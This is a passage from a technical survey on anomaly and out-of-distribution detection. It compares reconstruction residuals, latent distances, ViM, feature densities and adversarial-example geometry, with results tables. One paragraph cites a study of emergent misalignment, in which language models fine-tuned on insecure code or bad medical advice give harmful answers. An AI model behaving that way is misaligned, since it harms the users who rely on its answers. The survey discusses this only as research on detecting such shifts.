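Denouden and colleagues add the latent Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error, without using a probability model. They first divide each by its standard deviation on held-out normal images so that neither dominates. They train a separate autoencoder on each MNIST digit and treat the other nine digits as anomalies.

The comparison used the bottleneck size where reconstruction error alone worked best, which gives reconstruction error an advantage. At 5 per cent false alarms, reconstruction error missed 42 per cent of anomalies on average over the ten digits, and the sum missed 31 per cent. The effect varied widely between digits. With 3 as the normal digit, using the sum reduced the share missed from 72 to 41 per cent, but with 5 it increased the share from 27 to 66 per cent.

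The benefit also depends on the width of the bottleneck. These are the AUROC values with 2 as the normal digit.

| Latent coordinates | Reconstruction error | Sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 512 | 0.691 | 0.662 |

A wider bottleneck makes reconstruction error less effective at detecting anomalies, but adding the latent distance makes up for this loss with up to 64 latent coordinates. With 512, adding the latent distance makes detection worse, perhaps because a covariance matrix of that size is hard to estimate.

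Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection using normalizing flows on the data manifold*, add a distance penalty to a flow's likelihood. They reserve some of the flow's output coordinates for the position on the manifold and the rest for deviations from it. Setting the deviations to zero and running the flow backwards gives a reproduction of the input. The anomaly score is

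−log p(x) + λ × (penalty on the difference between x and its reproduction).

They illustrate the idea with a half circle that has more data along some parts than others. Of two points equally far from the arc, one may project onto a dense part and the other onto a sparse part. They argue that a detector should tolerate a larger residual near the dense part.

The table gives their AUROC values with ten manifold coordinates. The Huber penalty is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so it penalises large errors less than the squared error does.

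| Normal data against OOD data | Likelihood alone | With squared error | With Huber penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN against MNIST | 0.662 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 against MNIST | 0.002 | 0.930 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.486 | 0.688 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.065 |

Razavi and colleagues conclude that using both terms improves detection significantly, but the result depends heavily on the data and on the form of the penalty. Even with both terms, house numbers look far more normal than CIFAR-10 images. A distance penalty can correct a reversed likelihood only if the model reproduces the foreign images badly, and house numbers are probably simple enough for it to reproduce well. Adding the compressed file size raises the detection score on this pair to 0.921, but lowers it from 0.986 to 0.081 when the data sets are swapped.

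### Why compression should increase the gain

Nathan and colleagues use sets to predict when a second score will help. They divide anomalies by whether the model reproduces them well (A₊) or poorly (A₋), and by whether a hypothetical expert could pick them out from the latent coordinates alone (A_d) or not (A_u). Even a perfect latent score detects only A_d, while reconstruction error detects A₋. Flagging everything that either score flags therefore detects A_d ∪ A₋.

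If the model has nearly as many latent coordinates as there are pixels, it reproduces almost everything, so A₋ is almost empty and reconstruction error adds little. Stronger compression discards more information, so A₋ grows and A_d shrinks. Every latent score can then detect fewer anomalies, and reconstruction error can detect more.

The prediction that scoring both kinds of anomaly helps is convincing, but the size of the gain rests on assumptions. Nathan and colleagues suppose that strong compression leaves roughly half of the anomalies in A₋, and that these are mostly the ones latent scores cannot find, so using both scores would catch nearly all anomalies. If each score finds 50 of 100 anomalies, together they find 100 if the two sets do not overlap, 75 if they overlap as much as independent sets would, and 50 if they are the same. Both scores find Pegasus with heavy wings, and both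 miss an anomaly that is reproduced well and whose code lies among ordinary codes.

Denouden and colleagues' results match this prediction in reverse. They started from reconstruction error and added a latent score, which helped more as compression weakened, up to a point.

### Sevens and eights among ones

Nathan and colleagues tested the prediction in the digit experiment described earlier, with 120 sevens and 120 eights hidden among ones. Their four manifolds included PCA with 245 components, which kept 99.5 per cent of the variance, and PCA with 84, which kept 95 per cent. They took the union of each latent score with reconstruction error and, separately, its union with isolation forest, which was the best latent score on its own.

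The table gives recall averaged over the latent scores. For the autoencoder with 245 coordinates, the averages are calculated from the individual results and differ from those printed in the paper.

| Manifold | Reconstruction error alone | Latent scores alone | Latent scores with reconstruction error | Latent scores with isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, 245 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
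| Autoencoder, 245 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| PCA, 84 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Autoencoder, 30 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Adding reconstruction error raised recall by just under 0.2 with 245 coordinates, by 0.3 with 84 and by about 0.4 with 30. Of the two scores, isolation forest worked better under weak compression and reconstruction error under strong compression. Both patterns fit the prediction, but they come from a single data set, and the result for 30 coordinates comes only from an autoencoder.

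Nathan and colleagues report that, in the best case, mean recall rose from 50 to 84 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when they added isolation forest instead. The 50 per cent is an average that includes reconstruction error, which has a recall of 73 per cent. The four latent scores alone average 45 per cent.

Taking a union cannot lower recall, as Nathan and colleagues acknowledge. It also increases the number of flagged images, from 240 to as many as 480. On the 30-coordinate autoencoder, the unions with reconstruction error had a mean F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for reconstruction error alone. On each of the other three manifolds, the best single detector also had a higher F1 than the unions did on average.

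The best unions had about the same F1 as reconstruction error alone. Combining it with isolation forest raised recall from 0.73 to 0.88 and left F1 at 0.73. These figures imply that the union flagged about 340 images, roughly 100 more than reconstruction error alone. About 36 of the extra images were anomalies, and the rest were false alarms. An astronomer who checks every candidate by hand may gladly accept the extra false alarms to find more anomalies, but the result does not show that the union ranks images better. Testing that would require comparing the union with the 340 images with the highest reconstruction error.

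Another of their results is better evidence that the scores complement each other. On the PCA manifold with 84 components, the union of isolation forest and LOF had a recall of 78.8 per cent and a precision of 44.7 per cent. Adding reconstruction error raised recall to 85 per cent and left precision almost unchanged at 44.9 per cent. Reconstruction error detected some anomalies on this manifold that all four latent scores missed.

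Nathan and colleagues regard the 7s as extreme 1s, like the giant horse, and the 8s as a new shape, like Pegasus. Stronger compression helped the autoencoder's residual detect the 8s, raising the number found from 73 of 120 with 245 coordinates to 105 with 30. However, the PCA residual detected more 7s than 8s at both sizes, and isolation forest detected 102 of the 8s from the larger autoencoder's codes. We therefore cannot tell from an anomaly's meaning which kind of score will detect it.

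### What a second score costs

A fair comparison allows every detector the same share of false alarms. If two independent tests each have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a normal input passes both with probability 0.95², so the union has a rate of

1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent.

If the two distances are independent, each test must have a false-alarm rate of 1 − √0.95 = 2.53 per cent to bring the total back to 5 per cent. Hubert and colleagues' chart uses 2.5 per cent on each axis, which gives 4.94 per cent in total.

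Stricter thresholds make each score less sensitive. Suppose the two scores follow independent standard Gaussians on normal data, and an anomaly raises one or both by some number of standard deviations. The sum method adds the two scores and applies one threshold. The table gives the recall at a total false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| Shift in first and second score | First score alone | Union | Sum |
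|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Compared with the first score alone, the union loses 5 percentage points of recall if that score would have been enough, and gains 81 if the anomaly shows up only in the second. The sum is better when an anomaly is moderately unusual in both respects, such as a slightly heavy Pegasus with small wings, because the two pieces of evidence add up. When only one score carries a signal, the other adds only noise to the sum, so the union is the better choice for catching both Pegasus and the giant horse.

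### How a joint density weights the evidence

A joint density also combines the two parts into one number, but the model sets the weights. If normal data are Gaussian and have the same variance v in every discarded direction, then

−2 log p(x) = T² + Q/v + constant.

With 30 latent coordinates and 784 pixels, T² averages 30 on normal inputs, with a standard deviation of 7.7, and Q/v averages 754, with a standard deviation of 38.8. An anomaly with a T² of 80 and an average Q/v is more than six standard deviations above the mean on a T² chart. The joint density depends on the sum of T² and Q/v. The anomaly's sum is 50 above average, which is only 1.3 standard deviations, and about one normal input in ten scores higher.

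Although the density is correct here, ordinary variation in 754 residual directions masks a strong signal in the other 30. Standardising the two scores separately, as Denouden and colleagues do, prevents this. The problem is not necessarily severe on real data, since Pidhorskyi and colleagues report that both factors of their density mattered on MNIST.

### Correlated scores and calibration

The more the two scores flag the same anomalies, the less recall the second one can add, but we need examples of anomalies to measure this overlap. The scores' correlation on normal data affects the false-alarm rate, and we can measure it without anomalies.

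Correlation between the scores is a minor problem for the union. Two tests that each flag 5 per cent of normal inputs have a total false alarm rate of 5 per cent if they always flag the same ones and 10 per cent if they never do. If each threshold is set to give 2.53 per cent false alarms and the scores are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, the total is about 4.6 per cent, slightly below the 5 per cent target. Correlation affects the sum more: a threshold that gives 5 per cent false alarms for independent scores gives 9 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, because the two scores then tend to be high on the same normal inputs.

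The simplest solution is to calculate the combined score on held-out normal data and set the threshold from those values, which accounts for any correlation between the two scores. To flag inputs that are anomalous on either score, we can find the share of held-out normal inputs that score at least as high as the new input on each score, then use the smaller share as the combined score.

Setting thresholds from held-out data also avoids relying on a theoretical distribution. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Verdonck (2008) report in *Robust PCA for skewed data and its outlier map* that existing robust PCA methods tend to flag too many points when the original measurements are skewed. But using two tests increases the amount of held-out data required. By the ranking argument described earlier, each test at 2.5 per cent needs at least 39 normal images, rather than the 19 needed for a single test at 5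 per cent.

As with DUO, normal data cannot show which score should get more weight. Dividing by standard deviations puts the scores on the same scale, but a score with no information about the anomalies then counts as much as a good one. This may explain Denouden and colleagues' result with the digit 5. Pidhorskyi and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data that included outliers, so their F1 scores are higher than a user with only normal data should expect.

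## Does the distinction hold for the internal features of classifiers and language models?

Many current OOD detectors, including SubspaceAD and PatchCore, score a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. Normal features also vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a detector can measure both an input's residual and its position among the normal features. But the network discards part of the input, so an image far from all normal images in pixel space can have ordinary features, in which case neither measurement will detect it.

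### What a classifier discards

An image classifier computes a feature vector h and then gives each class i a score, its logit:

lᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ.

The softmax function turns the logits lᵢ into probabilities by dividing each exp(lᵢ) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Training only rewards a high probability for the right class, so it does little to make the network keep information that doesn't help to tell the classes apart. A classifier that sorts horses into small and large needs only their size coordinate. If it keeps only that coordinate, it gives Pegasus the same features as a wingless horse of the same size, and the tall, light horse the same features as an average one.

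Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show this feature collapse in a small example. They trained a network to separate two round clouds of points in a plane. The network mapped the plane almost onto a line, and it mapped a marked point far from both clouds to the same place as one of them.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear model to explain why training favours collapse. The class is y = ±1, and each input is x = ya + s, where a is the direction that separates the classes and s is everything else. The model computes features Ax, and training penalises large entries in A. Responding to directions perpendicular to a raises the penalty without improving classification, so the best model ignores them. If a foreign input differs from a normal one by a vector δ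 perpendicular to a, its features differ by Aδ = 0. The argument assumes that the perpendicular variation can't help cancel noise along a, which may not hold for real data.

As with latent coordinates, two inputs with identical features get the same score from any method that uses only those features. In practice, the features of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs usually overlap only partly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

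The same paper estimates the unavoidable error by training a linear classifier on labelled features of normal and foreign images, which a real detector never has. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of images from outside the ImageNet classes. A non-linear classifier might do somewhat better, so the figure is an estimate, not a strict limit.

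### Keeping more of the input

Earlier layers have discarded less information, but they contain more variation that is irrelevant to detection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *ViM* that adding lower-level features to a Mahalanobis detector reduced its average AUROC from 0.866 to about 0.56.

Another option is to constrain the network during training. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) discusses the bi-Lipschitz constraint, which requires that for any two inputs

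K_L × input distance ≤ feature distance ≤ K_U × input distance,

with positive constants K_L and K_U. The lower limit prevents different inputs from collapsing together, and the upper limit prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues approximate this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. Suppose a layer returns x + g(x), and g changes any distance by a factor of at most 0.5. Two inputs at distance 1 then have outputs between 0.5 and 1.5 apart, so the layer cannot collapse them to the same point.

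With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as OOD data, one of their models had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. A second model improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained models also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections. It also reports that training a classifier to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

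Van Amersfoort and colleagues' network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 640 features, so the lower limit cannot hold for all possible images. The network must still lose some directions, and the constraint only makes it less likely to lose the ones that matter.

### Residuals and class scores in ViM

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines a feature residual with the classifier's logits. Wang and colleagues first shift the features so that the logits need no bias terms. They then find the subspace in which the training features vary most, much as PCA does, and measure the length r of the part of each feature vector that lies outside that subspace. This residual detects features that are off the main subspace but does not indicate which class an input resembles.

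The method turns the residual into the logit of an extra, "virtual" class:

l₀ = αr, where α = (average highest logit) / (average residual), both on training data.

The multiplier α puts the residual on the same scale as the real logits. The anomaly score is the softmax probability of the virtual class:

ViM = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ exp(lᵢ)).

For example, let α = 2. An input with logits 10, 2 and 1 and a residual of 4 has a virtual logit of 8 and a score of 0.12. Raising the residual to 6 raises the score to 0.88, as does lowering the highest logit from 10 to 6 with the residual still at 4. An input can therefore look abnormal because it leaves the subspace or because it resembles none of the classes.

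Wang and colleagues tested the score on BiT, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Their four OOD sets contained textures, plant and animal species, varied web photographs, and images selected to fool detectors. The energy score in the table uses only the logits. The figures are AUROC values, except in the last column.

| OOD data | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
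| Textures | 0.811 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.989 | 8.16 |
| Selected to fool detectors | 0.636 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.839 | 5.16 |
| Web photographs | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.831 | 0.915 | 5.04 |
| Species | 0.845 | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 4.65 |

The residual works best on textures, which lie furthest outside the subspace, and worst on species, which lie closest to it. Logits work better than the residual on species and web photographs, so the two scores complement each other. With a stronger classifier pretrained on more classes, ViM's advantage almost disappeared, with an average of 0.962 against 0.960 for the Mahalanobis distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also finds that ViM does not consistently beat its competitors across models and data sets.

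Logits are also an imperfect substitute for a distance along the manifold. If a feature vector moves outwards within the subspace towards one class, that class's logit rises and the residual stays the same, so the ViM score falls. ViM would therefore rate a feature-space version of the giant horse as more normal than an ordinary member of its class.

### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis distance would detect the giant. The usual version for classifiers computes the distance from a feature vector to each class mean and takes the smallest. Nearest-neighbour scores need no class labels. When either score uses all the feature directions, it also measures deviations outside the main subspace, as T² did for Pegasus with all three components, so it is not purely on-manifold.

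A detector can also apply the Mahalanobis distance to the residual alone. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) trains a small autoencoder on the features that a frozen network computes from normal medical images. Its score is rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is now the whole residual vector and Σ is its covariance on normal images.

Averaged over five tests with tissue, X-ray and skin images, this score had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.816 for the residual's plain length. Both used the same autoencoder, so the improvement came entirely from the scoring. A PCA residual scored 0.850 and a class-based Mahalanobis distance 0.853, so the advantage over simpler methods was small. For unfamiliar types of skin lesion, the new score reached only 0.592.

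In one of Di Salvo and colleagues' tests, the low-variance directions of the residual were more informative than the high-variance ones. The ratio of foreign to normal squared deviations was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions. This result contrasts with MacGregor and Kourti's earlier warning against dividing by tiny variances.

No single weighting of the principal components suits every anomaly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful components raised its AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those components required the OOD data, and the best choice for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

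### Training on artificial outliers of both kinds

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) build the distinction into the classifier's training in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*. They add an extra class for abnormal inputs and fill it with artificial outliers, which they generate with a variational autoencoder that also receives the class label.

For outliers off the manifold, they compute the derivatives of the decoder at a training image. These derivatives span the tangent directions. They then pick a random unit vector v perpendicular to all of them and add it to the image:

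x̃ = x + βv, with β drawn between 0.1 and 1.

With 784 pixels and eight latent coordinates, there are 776 independent directions perpendicular to the manifold. The changes mostly affect the background, where normal digits hardly vary.

To generate outliers on the manifold, they fit a Gaussian to the latent codes of each class and find the ellipsoid that contains 95 per cent of them. They then decode random points on its surface, which produces images of distorted digits or clothes. These points lie at the edge of a class, so some may still be acceptable inputs.

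The table compares the AUROC of the resulting classifier with that of two detectors trained without artificial outliers. The detector in the last column uses only an ordinary classifier's highest class probability.

| Normal data against OOD data | Trained on outliers | Mahalanobis | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits against letters | 0.996 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| Clothes against digits | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.706 |
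| Digits 0–4 against digits 5–9 | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.942 |
| Five types of clothes against five others | 0.925 | 0.795 | 0.801 |

Training on outliers helps a lot in some cases but not with unseen digits, where the ordinary classifier does slightly better. Vernekar and colleagues chose training settings using one OOD set for each kind of normal data, so the method did not rely on normal data alone. They credit the on-manifold outliers with a substantial gain but report results only for on-manifold and off-manifold outliers together, so their separate contributions are unknown. All the images were small and greyscale.

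### Large pretrained image encoders

Encoders such as DINOv2 learn from large, varied image collections without class labels, so they are less likely to discard information that a narrow classifier would ignore. Yang and colleagues compared DINOv2 with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on eight data sets that each contain one type of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples. The table gives the false-alarm rate of a Mahalanobis detector that catches 95 per cent of the OOD images, so lower is better.

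| Features | Other types of image | New classes of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, guided by DINOv2 | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, trained further on the data set | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The unchanged encoder detects other types of image almost perfectly, but it is the worst at detecting new classes, which differ more in meaning than in general appearance. Further training on the narrow data set removes most of its advantage on other types of image. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly reports that training DINOv2 further on ImageNet worsened detection on three of four OOD sets.

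The guided version takes DINOv2's features, removes the directions that separate the classes, and trains ResNet-50 to predict what remains, alongside its normal task. This improved the results in both columns. Even without guidance, collapse was only partial, since foreign images had larger feature components outside the class subspace than normal images in 38 of 40 comparisons. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that unguided training loses all information about the type of image, but only for an idealised model.

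*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained ResNet-50 models. As the models' classification accuracy increased, average detection performance first improved and then declined.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested whether strong features still need a sophisticated detector. They compared a single Gaussian, scored by Mahalanobis distance, with ReSCOPED, which fits a small diffusion model to the features. If s(z) is this model's estimate of the gradient of the log density at z, ReSCOPED computes

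T(z) = |s(z)|² / (−trace of the derivatives of s at z).

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) = −z, so T is |z|²/d. T is close to 1 for typical samples, near 0 at the centre and large far outside the typical region. ReSCOPED flags values of T that are rare among normal inputs, so it is a form of typicality test.

The table gives AUROC values for three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The last column averages the results on two near-OOD sets for 200 ImageNet classes. Each cell shows the Gaussian's result, then ReSCOPED's.

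| Encoder | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet classes against near-OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 and 0.864 | 0.707 and 0.614 |
| Base | 0.923 and 0.919 | 0.797 and 0.834 |
| Large | 0.970 and 0.969 | 0.887 and 0.882 |

Larger encoders improve both detectors and almost eliminate the difference between them. The best pixel-based diffusion detectors scored about 0.88 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. However, an encoder trained on a very large image collection has probably seen objects like those in CIFAR-100, so these tests measure whether inputs are new to the data set rather than to the encoder.

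### Densities fitted to features

Likelihood is also more useful when computed on features instead of pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted a diffusion model to the features of a small pretrained classifier. In a later comparison by Bhuyan (2026), *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, this method separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939. Kamkari and colleagues' pixel likelihoods scored about 0.06 on the same pair. Järve and colleagues prove that likelihood is the best possible score if OOD data are uniformly distributed. By Le Lan and Dinh's argument, whether OOD data are uniform depends on the coordinates, and features may simply be better coordinates than pixels.

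Bhuyan fitted separate diffusion models to the features of DINOv2, ResNet-50 and CLIP, an encoder that learns to match images with captions. The method ranks each of a test image's likelihoods among those of held-out normal images and uses the most anomalous rank, after correcting for the number of ranks compared. The table shows AUROC values with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 images with added damage such as blur.

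| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| Likelihood, DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| Likelihood, ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three likelihoods combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |

Each encoder's likelihood does poorly on some anomalies that another's can detect, and the combination is the only method in the table to score above 0.94 in every column. Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's poor result on corrupted images to features that barely change when an image is corrupted. But nearest neighbours reach 0.867 with the same encoder, so the features still contain much of the evidence and the fitted density misses it. Nearest neighbours with DINOv2 also beat the combination when CIFAR-100 was the normal data, scoring 0.930 against 0.892 for CIFAR-10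 and 0.881 against 0.806 for house numbers.

### Do language-model activations lie near a manifold?

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers at every layer, called an activation vector. There is little direct evidence about the overall geometry of these vectors. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) assumes that they concentrate near an r-dimensional manifold, meaning that at least a share 1 − δ of them lie within a distance ε of it, with r far smaller than the number of entries in each vector. Its off-manifold score is the average distance to the nearest activation vectors from normal operation, which one can compute whether or not a manifold exists.

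Other work looks for manifolds of single concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) studies the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, each a list of 4,096 numbers per token, for concepts such as temperature and colour. To test whether the model uses the path that a concept traces through these activations, the paper shifts an activation along it step by step. The prompts follow a template for each concept, so even a clear curve would not imply that the activations for ordinary text as a whole lie near one surface.

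*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on a language model's activations and uses it to keep deliberate changes to those activations realistic, because crude changes make the language model's text less fluent. This suggests that moving activations outside their usual region matters, but it is not a test of OOD detection.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the tokens of each prompt as a cloud of points. The cloud's estimated dimension peaks in the early to middle layers and rises when the text loses its meaning. A linear classifier using these dimensions detected malicious prompts with 90 to 95 per cent accuracy. However, a malicious prompt need not be out-of-distribution, and the paper mentions OOD detection only as a possible use.

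Barkley and colleagues most directly tested whether distance signals unfamiliar inputs. They averaged each text's activations over its tokens and applied the same two detectors as for images. In one test, the OOD inputs were requests outside a digital assistant's known categories. In the other, film reviews were the normal inputs and texts from other collections were OOD. BERT is an older language model, and Qwen3 is a more recent family. Each cell shows the Gaussian's AUROC, then ReSCOPED's.

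| Model | Assistant requests | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 and 0.815 | 0.965 and 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 and 0.856 | 0.939 and 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 and 0.861 | 0.934 and 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 and 0.900 | 0.951 and 0.949 |

Distance from normal activations clearly helps detect unfamiliar texts, and the two detectors' results again converge as the model grows. But both detectors use all directions at once, so the results don't show whether the unfamiliar texts lie off a manifold or in an empty part of it. The simple Gaussian on BERT still has the best score for film reviews, so a larger model is not always better.

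The choice of distance measure can reverse a conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines how activation distance relates to harmful answers in models trained on bad examples. For a Gemma 3 model trained on insecure code, straight-line distance and cosine distance, which compares only directions, gave correlations of opposite sign. The activations pointed in similar directions but varied widely in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured differences in length.

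For example, take a normal activation of length 100. A second activation, 5 degrees away with length 150, is 51 units from it. A third, 20 degrees away with length 100, is 35 units from it. The second is more unusual by straight-line distance, but the third is more unusual by cosine distance. The same reversal did not occur in a Gemma model trained on bad medical advice, so a distance that works for one model may need checking before use on another.

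## Do adversarial examples lie off the manifold?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model makes an error on it. If x is an image of class c and g is a classifier, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

g(x + δ) ≠ c, with no entry of δ larger than ε in absolute value.

The usual limit on adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images is ε = 8/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and people can hardly see changes this small. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines an ordinary network that classifies 94.8 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero.

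A popular explanation of adversarial examples is that they lie just off the data manifold, where training has little effect on the classifier. If so, a detector of off-manifold anomalies might detect them.

### Directions that training leaves alone

A 30-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional pixel space has 754 normal directions at every point, and clean training data hardly vary along any of them. Suppose a classifier labels a horse as large if size + w × wings is positive. If no training horse has wings, the second term is always zero during training, so w keeps its random starting value. If w = 2, adding wings of only 0.2 to a small horse of size −0.3 raises the total to 0.1, and the classifier labels it large.

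Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the same thing happens in a small neural network. Its output is Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x), and the training data lie on a flat subspace. Each training step changes wᵢ by a combination of training inputs, all of which lie in the subspace, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to it never changes. With high probability, the slope of the output in the normal directions is then at least

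√(kℓ / 2mn),

where ℓ of the n input directions are normal and k of the m neurons are active. With n = 784, ℓ = 754 and half the neurons active, the slope is at least 0.49. If the output is 2 and the slope stays constant, a change of length 4 is enough to bring it to zero, while an image with entries of about 1 has length 28.

A steep slope does not guarantee that the label flips. A second theorem guarantees a flip and shows that the same direction works for every input, but it applies only when there are far more normal directions than neurons. With 754 normal directions, the network can have at most three neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this restriction to their method of proof.

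Starting with smaller weights reduces the problem. So does penalizing large weights, which gradually shrinks those that make no difference on the data. In a test on digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made the network harder to fool with changes in the normal directions, but had almost no effect on changes within the data subspace. Shrinking these weights can also make anomalies harder to detect. A classifier with w = 0 cannot confuse wings with size, but its output also contains no information about Pegasus's wings, which is the feature collapse described earlier.

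### Do real attacks move in normal directions?

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) measured the directions of adversarial changes for classifiers trained on points from circles. In a plane, where a circle has one tangent and one normal direction, 88 per cent of the changes were within 10 degrees of the normal, compared with an expected 11 per cent of random directions. With up to 500 normal directions, nearly all changes were within 20 degrees of the normal space. This is much weaker evidence that the changes point off the manifold, because a random direction would then typically be within about 3 degrees.

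Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ran a similar test on images of the letters A to J. They generated the images by shifting, scaling, rotating and shearing letters from 1,000 fonts, so they could search the true manifold for the point nearest to each adversarial example. It was almost always the original image, which means the adversarial change was almost perpendicular to the manifold. But with only six transformation parameters and 784 pixels, a random change would be nearly perpendicular too. The experiment therefore shows that these adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but not that normal directions are more dangerous than tangent ones.

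More recently, *GeoDetect* (2026) tested the off-manifold view on CLIP's features. As that view predicts, adversarial images had larger components than clean images in the feature directions that clean images rarely use. This suggests that a detector could look for a shift off the manifold in features as well as in pixels.

### Errors on the manifold

Other early work found adversarial examples without leaving the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After 50 million training points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison,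 the outer sphere is 0.3 away, and the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier. If it misclassifies a share e of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − e) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − e) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability e. The reason is that in 500 dimensions each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√500 = 0.045, so nearly all points are close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as north. The errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole, but even a cap with 1 per cent of the area comes within about 0.10 of the equator. The limit is therefore 0.10 for an error rate of 1 in 100, and it rises to only 0.23 for 1 in 10 million.

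These misclassified points are not anomalies. The data are spread evenly over each sphere, so the points lie inside the normal support and are as common as their neighbours. They differ from other points only in that the classifier gets them wrong, so no residual or density score can single them out.

The result does not mean that such errors are inevitable. With unlimited training data, a simpler network in the same study learned to separate the spheres perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest number of points. The method links every pair of points less than about 1.5 apart. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart, so the links connect the points on the inner sphere to one another and leave those on the outer sphere isolated.

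A classifier with a given error rate can also be more robust on real images than on the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the data, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance was 1.3, so the error rate alone cannot explain why the network's errors were so close.

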